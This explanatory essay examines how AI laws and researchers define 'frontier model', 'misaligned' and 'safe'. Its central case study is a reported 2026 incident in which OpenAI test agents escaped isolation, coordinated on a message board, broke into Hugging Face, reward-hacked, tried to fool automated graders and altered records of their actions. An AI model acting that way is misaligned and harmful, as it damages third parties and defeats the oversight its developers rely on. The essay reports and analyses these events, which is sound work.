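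A threshold can become too low as well as too high. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of operations a second it could theoretically perform. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to keep raising the figure to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became useless, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Something similar could happen with AI if falling prices let small firms train harmless models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

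A law could instead define the models it regulates by capability, which is closer to what legislators care about. A draft of SB 1047 would also have covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. But developers can measure a model's capabilities only after training it, and even then the results can be unclear, as METR's were for GPT-5.6 Sol. Risk is even harder to measure because it also depends on users and safeguards. A law based directly on risk would require someone to determine how dangerous a model is before anyone knew whether the developer had to investigate that danger.

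Laws could also regulate models because they are unfamiliar. American law already treats chemicals this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and anything not on the list counts as new and faces stricter rules. Under a similar law for AI, a model would leave the "frontier" class once regulators understood it well. This would suit a technology whose abilities often surprise its makers, but someone would still have to decide when a model was familiar enough, and would probably fall back on computing power or test scores.

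Regulators can also keep the computing threshold and correct it. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold and cover individual models that fall below it. California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law. The Commission can therefore react faster when training methods improve, but developers in the EU are less certain which models it will regulate next.

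Legislators can combine computing power with another measure, such as a company's size, although this creates other gaps. New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing, but the final version uses revenue instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A start-up could therefore spend $2 billion of its investors' money on training a frontier model and still not be "large", because it hasn't sold anything yet. It would have to report critical safety incidents but wouldn't need to publish a framework for preventing them.

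These objections are strongest if a threshold is supposed to identify dangerous models. They matter less for the main use in all four laws, which is to decide which developers must look for danger and report what they find. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody has a legal duty to examine that model. The American term "frontier model" fits this use better than the EU's "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which suggests that someone has investigated the model and found a risk, when it may mean only that the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it.

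## "Misaligned": one incident described by several parties

The state laws specify how many deaths make a catastrophe, but "misaligned" has no such threshold. People who call an AI system aligned often don't say what it is aligned with. They may mean that it tries to do what its developer intends, does what its user asks, or serves society's values.

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a letter telling a tenant who is behind on her rent that by law she must leave on Friday, when the law actually gives her two months. If the chatbot writes the letter, it does what its user asks but doesn't serve wider values. Whether it does what its developer intends depends on the developer. One company might train its chatbot not to help people deceive each other, while another might want it to write whatever customers ask for.

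Now suppose the landlord is honest and asks for a letter with the correct date, but the chatbot relies on an old version of the law and gives the tenant one month. It is trying to do what the developer, the landlord and the tenant all want. Someone who defines alignment by what a system is trying to do would call this a mistake, not misalignment, but the tenant may still lose her home a month early. An aligned system can therefore be unsafe, which is part of Khlaaf's case against treating alignment as evidence of safety.

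### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in isolated environments, without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents got onto the internet anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July and published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,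 2026). They reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The parties broadly agree on this outline but described it in different words.

| Party | Words | Motive implied | Fault implied | Remedy implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | "cyber incident", "hyperfocused" | too much zeal for the task | weak containment | fix the flaws and isolate tests better |
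| OpenAI, August | "misaligned" | aims other than the assigned ones | training, and missing safeguards | change the training and monitor agents |
| Wijk and colleagues | "cheat" | passing the test by fooling the scorer | left open | find out what caused the behaviour |
| Hugging Face | "attacker", "intrusion" | hostile | an outsider | stronger defences, and the police |
| Much of the press | "rogue" | a will of its own | the AI, or the company that lost control of it | regulation |
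| Cal OES | "cybersecurity incident" | none in particular | none in particular | none under SB 53 |

### From "hyperfocused" to "misaligned"

OpenAI filed its July account under "Security" on its website. Most of the remedies concerned computer security, although OpenAI said it also needed to strengthen its models' alignment. The word "hyperfocused" suggests that the agents had the right goal and pursued it too far.

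By August, OpenAI was calling the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This assumes a particular view of what the task was. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could exploit specific flaws in practice software, and retrieving a hidden answer was supposed to prove that they had. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two writers from the Institute for Law & AI, mentions another reading, on which the agents simply used every available means of solving the task, doing what OpenAI asked but not what it intended.

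The agents' reasoning supports OpenAI's view. One agent wrote that its instructions covered the practice target, not Hugging Face, and that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. It stopped, then resumed after another agent posted "GO" on their shared message board. Others refused to take part, and one described the break-ins as "clearly unethical". So at least some agents could tell what OpenAI intended, and "misaligned" describes some of them much better than others.

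"Misaligned" describes the agents, but much of the evidence concerns how OpenAI trained them. The company identified four patterns: reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting one another's goals. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It found a way to copy the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also values persistence, and it concedes in its technical report that it sometimes wants clever shortcuts. The first sense of "aligned" judges agents by what their developer intended, which was hard to state precisely in this case.

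In the technical report, OpenAI described the incident as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", which makes it sound like an unlucky combination of circumstances. Two findings support this description. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside the task when run with the instructions and software it uses in its products.

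These findings suggest that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting, but they don't suggest that the setting was rare. Tasks that no model had solved made up more than a fifth of the test, and agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

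### Stealing the answers or fooling the examiner

In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues judged the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They wrongly believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate.

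The first motive resembles a student's motive for breaking into the school office to steal the answers. The second is closer to the motive of a student who already has the answers and breaks in to learn how the examiner detects cheating. Locking up the answers would stop only the first student, because the second is trying to defeat the supervision. The two accounts overlap, though. In August, OpenAI still called the search for solutions a primary driver, but agreed that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answers.

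*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's summary (Greenblatt, 2026), also names the scorer as the most common reason for joining the attack. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and computing resources to share. Greenblatt was one of the three investigators, so his account does not independently confirm the findings. He adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The examiner they tried to fool was almost always a program, though readers may picture a person.

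These judgements rest largely on the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes while it works through a problem. This text reveals an agent's motives only if it reflects what produces the agent's behaviour. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators stated that the report notes every removal important to their conclusions.

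The report assigns little blame to OpenAI, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI was blameless, because Greenblatt notes that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a "major warning shot" and possibly the last.

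### "Attacker" and "rogue"

When Hugging Face first wrote of an "attacker", it supposed someone had either tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or used a freely available model that had none. It reported the break-in to law enforcement. In its next report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, it identified OpenAI's models as the source but still counted about 17,600 "attacker actions". Around the same time, Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

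"Attacker" had come to describe what the agents did, without implying that they were hostile. That makes sense for a company defending its servers, since it has to repair the same damage whatever the intruder's motive. The programmer Willison (2026) called the incident an "accidental cyberattack". The two words are compatible because the agents broke in deliberately but OpenAI had not intended an attack. By Lin and colleagues' definitions, the incident was a security problem for Hugging Face and a safety problem for OpenAI.

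"Rogue" is more ambiguous. A rogue trader exceeds his authority but may be trying to make money for his bank, while a rogue state is an enemy. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* asks how often models have "gone rogue" at companies that didn't disclose it, a phrase that could fit either sense. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* uses the word for Anthropic's models too, although Anthropic's incidents differed in that they involved test environments the company had accidentally left connected to the internet.

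The press did not settle on one motive either. On 22 July, Fortune (2026) described a "multistep plot of its own creation". A week later, Fortune wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The reasoning OpenAI published in August counts against the second description, because one agent noted that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". "Plot" isn't quite right, since some agents refused to join and others interfered with one another.

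Reporters who covered the August reports often blamed the company instead. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said that OpenAI had missed signs and failed to act on them. IANS, a security research firm, titled its article *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Both accounts assume that OpenAI could have stopped the agents in time, and there is good evidence for this. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test and advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

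American politicians proposed remedies that matched their explanations. Three state lawmakers, including California's Scott Wiener, warned of models "going rogue" and asked the leading companies for a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Congressman Ro Khanna told Mission Local that reinforcement learning, a method of training models with rewards, was "the exact issue" behind the incident, and he wanted a federal institute to regulate it. California's attorney general opened an investigation, which makes most sense if the company might have broken a law.

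### Misalignment or dangerous capability

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, offers a way to sort these explanations. Musheno separates dangerous capability from misalignment, which means that a model doesn't behave as its developers and users intended. A model that obediently helps a malicious user is dangerous but not misaligned. A model that isn't dangerous may still be misaligned, for example if it breaks a rule while trying to be helpful.

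The first example depends on the sense of "aligned". A model that helps a criminal does what its user asks, but it may be doing something its developer has forbidden, and it doesn't serve wider social values. Musheno's definition mentions developers and users together, so it doesn't settle cases where they want different things.

The distinction is clearer in OpenAI's case. On 8 May, during training, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet without permission and failed. It showed much the same tendency as the agents in July but did little harm, so this was misalignment without much dangerous capability. The break-in required both the tendency and the skills to act on it. An agent with all the skills of the July agents would still have the dangerous capability if it reported that a task was impossible and stopped, but it would not show the same misalignment.

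Someone who classifies the incident as misalignment will want to change how OpenAI trains and rewards its models. Those who see it as a matter of dangerous capability will want stronger isolation and tighter limits on who can use such models, because a criminal could deliberately use the same skills against Hugging Face. Musheno classifies it as both, and also faults OpenAI because, after earlier warnings, it fixed individual flaws and resumed training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* likewise describes the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

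### Whether the incident was reportable

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said the law wasn't meant to make every "cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable.

Because the incident caused no deaths, injuries or enormous damage, it could qualify only as the kind of critical safety incident in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that it might meet some of that category's conditions but probably not all. The hardest condition to meet was a materially greater catastrophic risk, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was physically injured.

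The law excludes only tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

Arnold and Llerena also noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The reports of 26 August, which came out after both their comments and Snow's statement, showed that some agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions. That strengthens the case for calling the behaviour deceptive. But OpenAI found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, only the automated task graders". A court might have to decide whether fooling a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer.

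European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them about the incident before it became public, according to The Indian Express. They described contacts with the company but did not say that it had filed a report required by the AI Act. OpenAI later filed an incident report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* shows that it concerned a different case, in which agents took over a disused website to exchange messages.

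In October, the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) calls this an investigation. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which also relies on reporting by Euronews, calls it a request for information and notes that the Commission has not found a breach. Specialists doubted that the EU AI Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official replied that it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, a commentary by Herbosch (2026), makes the clearest claim that the incident was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

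### Two decisions in September 2026

In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same month, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low".

OpenAI's tests measured how reliably a model kept to what it was allowed to do. Anthropic's rating is a judgement about risk, which also depends on how much harm a model could do and whether anyone would stop it in time. A model that sometimes exceeded its instructions could still pose a low risk if it had few dangerous skills or worked under close supervision. The two decisions therefore don't show which model is better aligned.

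## Telling a misunderstanding from a real disagreement, and what to do about each

Suppose one researcher says the agents that broke into Hugging Face were misaligned, and another says they weren't, because they were only doing the task OpenAI had given them. The two may disagree about what the agents did and why, or they may agree about that and differ only over which behaviour to call "misaligned".

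Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, it should be declared over. This can save people months of argument when they really have misunderstood each other, but a company could also dismiss a serious objection by calling it a misunderstanding.

### Disputes that disappear with the word

Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* with a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so the trunk stays between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They have nothing left to argue about once they notice that "going round" has two meanings. The man does go round the squirrel if it means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

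Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. If two people dispute a sentence about a squirrel because one of them thinks the animal is a mouse, their dispute is about the animal, even if other people's dispute over the same sentence is verbal.

A dispute can be verbal in this sense even if the word has one meaning for everyone. Suppose two officials both use "catastrophic" in whatever sense California's SB 53 gives it. One correctly remembers that the law requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, while the other thinks it requires more than 100. They will disagree about whether a disaster with 70 deaths is catastrophic until one of them looks up the statute.

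People can also seem to agree when they are using the same words to mean different things. A developer and a regulator may both sign a statement that a model "has no dangerous capabilities" while thinking of different capabilities. This is harder to notice than a verbal dispute because nobody is arguing.

Since people often can't define the words they use, Chalmers offers a test that doesn't require definitions:

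1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If they can't, it probably was.

If people who argued over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer had stopped using the word "murderer", they would still have disagreed about whether he had attacked his ex-wife with a knife. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else they can say about it without the word "planet".

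The parties may still disagree about language, such as whether everyone should use astronomical terms in the way most useful to scientists. Chalmers doesn't count that disagreement as a remaining part of the dispute, because it affects the parties' views on Pluto only through their views on the word "planet".

### Testing "this model is safe to release"

In a hypothetical example, a company has trained a general-purpose model. Its head of testing says, "This model is safe to release." An outside evaluator who has read her results says, "No, it is not."

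The first step is to ban "safe". They should also give up "dangerous", "harmless" and "secure", which would bring back the same problem.

Each then explains what they meant. The head of testing says the model refused 1,980 of 2,000 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The evaluator says it gave a wrong answer to one in 200 questions about drug doses. Neither disputes the other's figures, so this part of the argument was a misunderstanding. She was talking about people who want to do harm, and he was talking about mistakes that hurt the people who rely on the model.

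Chalmers's shortcut here is to replace the disputed word with two new ones. A model is safe₁ if it refuses nearly all requests for help with attacks, and safe₂ if its advice hardly ever injures anyone who follows it. Both people agree that the model is safe₁ but not safe₂. If one of them insisted that only safe₁ was *really* safe, Chalmers would ask what depended on that.

But they still disagree about whether the company should release the model on Monday. When they explain why, they find several disagreements that have nothing to do with the word "safe".

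The head of testing and the evaluator disagree about a fact. She thinks attackers will need at least a year to find a reliable way around the refusals, and the evaluator expects someone to publish one within a week. Before the release, the company could hire ten skilled people to spend a week looking for one. If they found one, it would prove her wrong, though a failed search wouldn't prove her right.

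They also disagree about values. Both expect clinics to use the model, and both estimate that each year it would catch 300 dosing errors staff would have missed and cause 40 they would not have made. She thinks 260 fewer errors a year is a good reason to release it. He thinks it is wrong to expose some patients to new errors without asking them, even if more patients benefit. Further tests might change the estimates, but they can't show how to weigh one patient's injury against another's recovery. Someone has to decide that, and both of them may care whether it is the company or the patients.

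Finally, they disagree about who must prove what. Nobody has run a trial to see whether the model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The head of testing wants to release the model unless someone gives her a reason to expect harm, while the evaluator wants the company to wait until it has shown that the model gives little help. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on the probability of harm. The choice depends partly on values, since the first rule risks releasing a harmful model and the second risks delaying a harmless one. The company can still adopt a rule before it sees any results. Anthropic applied something like the evaluator's rule to Mythos 5 at the CB-1 threshold but not at CB-2.

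So the dispute was partly verbal and partly real. To check whether a remaining disagreement is part of the original dispute, Chalmers asks whether reasonable people who settled it would then agree about the original sentence. None of these three disagreements would pass alone, because the head of testing and the evaluator would still disagree about the other two. The check works better if they consider each disagreement while imagining that they have settled the others.

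The test has an exception for disagreements about values. If the two also banned "should", "wrong" and "acceptable", they might have no words left to state their disagreement, but that wouldn't make it verbal. Chalmers gives the example of a language whose only moral word is "good". Its speakers couldn't state a moral dispute without that word, but the dispute might still be real.

Now suppose they settle all three points and agree to release the model with a warning about drug doses. The head of testing wants to print "safe" on the website, and the evaluator objects. They now disagree only about the word, but customers may rely on it when deciding whether to check the model's answers. Chalmers accepts that some verbal disputes matter. He mentions words in laws and contracts, and words such as "torture" and "terrorism", which can change people's attitudes to whatever they describe.

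### Arguing about what a word should mean

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain why people may have good reason to keep arguing over a word. In their example, Oscar and Callie have just tasted a chili they are cooking together. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, but each has a different cut-off for "spicy", so both may be saying something true. They are arguing about which cut-off to use, which matters because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice.

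Plunkett and Sundell use the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for a dispute in which people use a word to argue over what it should mean. They distinguish it from a dispute about what a word already means in some community. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in your country, you might point to someone and say "he is tall". A friend who contradicts you is probably making a factual claim about local usage. Similarly, two lawyers who disagree about what "frontier model" means in a statute are trying to work out what the law already says, whereas the legislators who debated the bill were negotiating what it should say.

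People can also negotiate the meaning of words that have no obvious sliding scale. Plunkett and Sundell borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who heard a radio debate about whether a list of the century's greatest athletes should include the racehorse Secretariat. Everyone knew what races the horse had won, but they disagreed about whether "athlete" should cover animals, perhaps because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of praise.

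Many arguments about AI terms are about how a word should be used. A company that classifies a capability as "High" or "Critical" has to add safeguards, so a dispute over the label can also be a dispute over what the company should do. When Kamala Harris asked whether deepfake abuse was not "existential" for its victim, she probably understood the summit's organisers and was proposing a different use of the word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue openly for a broader concept of AI safety, so readers can see that they are recommending a meaning.

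People who negotiate about a word often have a further motive. Plunkett and Sundell describe a couple who argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Their argument is about the quality of the cars, although they are having it because of the purchase. Similarly, two officials may argue about whether "AI safety" includes bias because they disagree about how to spend an institute's budget. Chalmers's test would help them find that disagreement.

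### Arguing with a shared meaning

Many philosophers hold that people who really disagree about what is legal or moral must mean the same thing by the words they use. Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh defend this view in *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation*. They discuss Plunkett and Sundell's example of Anne, who says that waterboarding is torture, and Ben, who says it is not. Ben reserves the word for pain as severe as that of organ failure or death, while Anne applies it to severe suffering inflicted to punish someone or obtain information. Plunkett and Sundell treat this difference in use as evidence that Anne and Ben mean different things by "torture".

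Schroeter and colleagues reply that a person's own use of a word can't alone determine its meaning. If it did, Ben could define torture as handing out sweets to prisoners, and everything he then said about torture would be true by his definition. Even Ben wouldn't accept this. He might change his mind after learning what waterboarding does to people, and he would think he had learned something about torture, not that he had changed what he meant by the word. He and Anne have been talking about the same thing, and he is trying to get it right. Laws also depend on people talking about the same thing, because a legal word has to cover the same acts in every court in a jurisdiction, whoever is arguing.

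They also use Plunkett and Sundell's reasoning against them. If Anne and Ben are negotiating, they must disagree about which definition best does a certain job, such as guiding the treatment of prisoners. But they probably have different views of the job too. If using a word differently shows that people mean different things by it, then these different views suggest that Anne and Ben have different jobs in mind, and that their supposed negotiation is also a misunderstanding.

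Plunkett and Sundell's best counterargument is that a real disagreement doesn't by itself prove that people's literal claims contradict each other. Suppose one person says that a helium nucleus has one proton, and another answers, "No, it has two." On a common theory of number words, the first sentence literally means "at least one" and the second "at least two", so both are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first speaker implied that there was exactly one. Anyone who thinks that Anne and Ben share a meaning therefore needs evidence beyond their disagreement, and Schroeter and colleagues offer people's willingness to accept correction.

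One test is to ask a developer who calls a model safe what she would say if it injured clinic patients. If she would say "I was wrong about the model", she probably means the same thing by "safe" as her critics do, but if she would say "I never meant that kind of harm", she probably means something different. It is better to ask before the release, because after an accident she has a reason to choose the second answer.

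Neither side says its account fits every dispute. Schroeter and colleagues agree that some disputes are negotiations, such as an argument among American senators over whether "infrastructure" included care for the elderly. The senators knew that the real question was whether to pass certain measures. Schroeter and colleagues suspect that people who want the right answer will soon turn from the word to the question behind it. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that a metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dispute about values.

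In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast agrees that some disputes about values are metalinguistic, but he distinguishes a word's core meaning from its other meaning. The core meaning is the minimum that speakers share, and it mainly helps them coordinate what they do. Speakers who share it can still disagree about the other meaning. The head of testing and the evaluator might share a core meaning for "safe", such as "unlikely to do serious harm when people use it", but disagree about what counts as serious.

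The choice between these theories affects how people judge a company's statement. If "safe" means whatever the company uses it to mean, a company with a lenient standard can truthfully call its model safe, but the same statement may be false if the word has a meaning the company shares with its customers. Under either theory, the two people in the example would have the same disagreements about attackers, patients and proof after applying Chalmers's test.

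### Essentially contested concepts

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that people never stop disputing the proper use of some concepts, such as art and democracy, and that they aren't simply confused. He called such concepts essentially contested. People use these words to praise something complex, and they give different weight to its parts. One person values democracy mainly because citizens can vote out a government, and another mainly because citizens take part in decisions themselves. Each knows that others disagree, and each can give good reasons for their own use of the word, but no argument settles the matter for everyone.

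Gallie compared this to a sport without a final match. The teams play in different styles; one might rely on speed, another on accuracy. Each team's supporters try to persuade everyone else that their team plays best, and the title of "champions" goes to whichever team has the most supporters at the time.

"Safe" has many of these features when people apply it to AI. It is a word of praise, and it covers injuries, crime, mental health and the loss of human control, which people rank differently. But Gallie added a condition to separate contested concepts from muddled ones. The rival users must all accept the authority of the same original example, as artists may look back to the same tradition of painting. It isn't clear that AI has such an example. Safety engineers look back to aircraft and power stations, while people who worry about extinction are thinking of machines that nobody has built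 yet. Some people arguing over "safe" may therefore be using the same word for different concepts.

If Gallie is right about a concept, nobody should expect a definition to end the dispute. People can still use the arguments to improve their own position and agree on a rule for a particular decision without agreeing on the concept.

### A standard vocabulary

A field can help prevent misunderstandings by adopting the same definitions. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) include this in their research and policy agenda, *AI Security Priorities*. They point out that groups use terms such as "AI security" and "alignment" in different senses, and argue that without shared definitions, researchers, funders and officials may miss chances to work together. They also think that even partial agreement would help a good deal and take fairly few resources.

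To rank the possible projects, they first interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. They combined the results as follows:

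cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A standard taxonomy of terms ranked tenth of 68 projects on this measure. The published list shows it ninth because the researchers moved one project to their other list. The taxonomy was not in the top ten for importance, where a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first.

The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers converted the ratings. They replaced the scores 1 to 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The taxonomy averaged 15.2 after this conversion. That average and the published spread fit ten ratings: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. The experts mostly thought a shared vocabulary was worth having, but if the one person who gave a 5 had given a 4, the average would have been 6.2 and the taxonomy would have dropped out of the top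 ten for cost-effectiveness.

The main objection to a standard vocabulary is that it can hide a real disagreement. If a committee of security specialists defined "AI safety" as protection from weapons and cyberattacks, people who worry about discrimination could no longer use the term for their concern, even though nobody had refuted their view. Gekker and colleagues recognise this and warn against standardising too early. They want a glossary to record competing definitions where people disagree about more than words. They suggest a resource that editors would keep updating, with a simple definition for the public and a more exact one for researchers.

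A glossary also has to change what people understand. Gekker and colleagues report no evidence that a glossary has done this in AI, and they list comprehension tests as future work. Participants in Kris De Meyer's workshop forgot the two senses of "risk" within two hours, which is discouraging. Better evidence comes from climate science.

### Probability words in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses seven standard phrases for probabilities, each with a fixed meaning. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "virtually certain" means one above 99%.

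In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how the public understands these phrases, using 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences, such as one saying that heatwaves would "very likely" become more frequent, and estimated the probability that each sentence conveyed. Some saw only the phrase, while others also saw its numerical range beside it.

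Most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, but the IPCC uses it to mean more than 90%. Participants generally understood the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50% than intended, for both high and low probabilities.

FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people understood the phrases as the IPCC meant them when they saw only words, compared with 40% when they also saw numbers. For the most extreme phrases, adding numbers doubled the share of people who understood them correctly. The pattern was much the same across the samples.

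These results are the strongest argument for a standard vocabulary, but they also show that publishing definitions isn't enough. The IPCC had published definitions of its phrases, and most readers still misunderstood them. In an earlier American experiment by Budescu and colleagues, people departed from the official meanings even when they had access to them. Readers did better when the definition was in the sentence, but more than half still got it wrong.

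Another experiment by the group, published in 2012, found that people's readings varied with their politics and their views on climate change. As in the example of two listeners who hear "dangerous", people with different priors understood the same word differently. Translation adds another difficulty. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's meanings and varied more from person to person.

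Budescu (2016) proposed to an IPCC meeting that authors print a range of numbers with each probability phrase. "Likely" might stand for 60% to 85% by default, and an author with better data could write "Likely (65%–75%)". He argued that this would suit readers who prefer words and those who prefer numbers, and would make the reports easier to understand across languages.

The IPCC studies measured what members of the public understood, not what anyone did afterwards, so they can't show whether officials would make better decisions with a glossary of AI terms. The IPCC also had an easier task, because each of its phrases refers to a range on one scale. A definition of "safe" has to specify the harm and the user before anyone can attach a number to it.

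### Redesigning a concept

Conceptual engineers ask what job a concept should do, then try to change the concept so that it does that job better. Chalmers recommends something similar for questions such as "What is belief?" or "What is meaning?" Philosophers can list the jobs they want the concept to do and see what could do each one, instead of looking for the one true answer.

People might use the word "safe" to decide whether a company may release a model, whether a hospital may buy it, and which research a charity should fund. A hospital would need a definition that mentions its patients and staff, but that definition would be useless to a developer who doesn't yet know who the customers will be. So people may need several concepts, and they can stop arguing about which one should be called "safe".

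The best argument for redesigning a concept is that it makes the concept's purpose explicit. Legislators already redesign concepts when they write a definition for a particular statute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini redesigned "AI safety" by asking which concept would do most to reduce harm. Critics could then question both that goal and the prediction that the chosen concept would serve it best.

The main objection is that nobody controls how other people use a word. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. It had more authority over its subject than any organisation has over AI, but some planetary scientists still reject the definition. The philosopher Herman Cappelen, who has written at length in support of conceptual engineering, thinks people have very little control over what their words mean.

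A new definition can also replace the original question with a different one. If a company redefined "safe" as "refuses 99% of harmful requests", it could show that its model was safe by that definition, but it wouldn't have answered a customer who had asked whether the model might hurt someone.

### Leaving a shared word loose

Sometimes people work together well without agreeing on what a word means. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how this happened at a natural history museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators, who wanted different things from it. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that each group could use in its own way but all recognised as the same thing.

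Maps of California were one example. The amateurs' maps showed trails, campsites and good places to collect animals, while the biologists' maps divided the state into ecological zones. Both had the same outline, so an amateur could report where she had found an animal and a biologist could place it in a zone, without either having to learn the other's way of seeing the state.

"AI safety" may work similarly. Researchers who study bias and researchers who study extinction can attend the same summit and share methods for examining models, although they would never agree on a definition of safety. The American and Chinese governments have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents before settling which incidents it covers, and they might still be negotiating if they had needed a definition first.

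The objection to a loose word is that it only postpones the disagreement. If an AI agent breaks into a Chinese website, an American official will have to decide whether to report it, and by then it will be too late to discover that the two governments meant different things by "incident". A loose word can also help someone avoid a commitment. A company can promise to "prioritise safety" to two audiences with opposite demands and satisfy both until it has to act.

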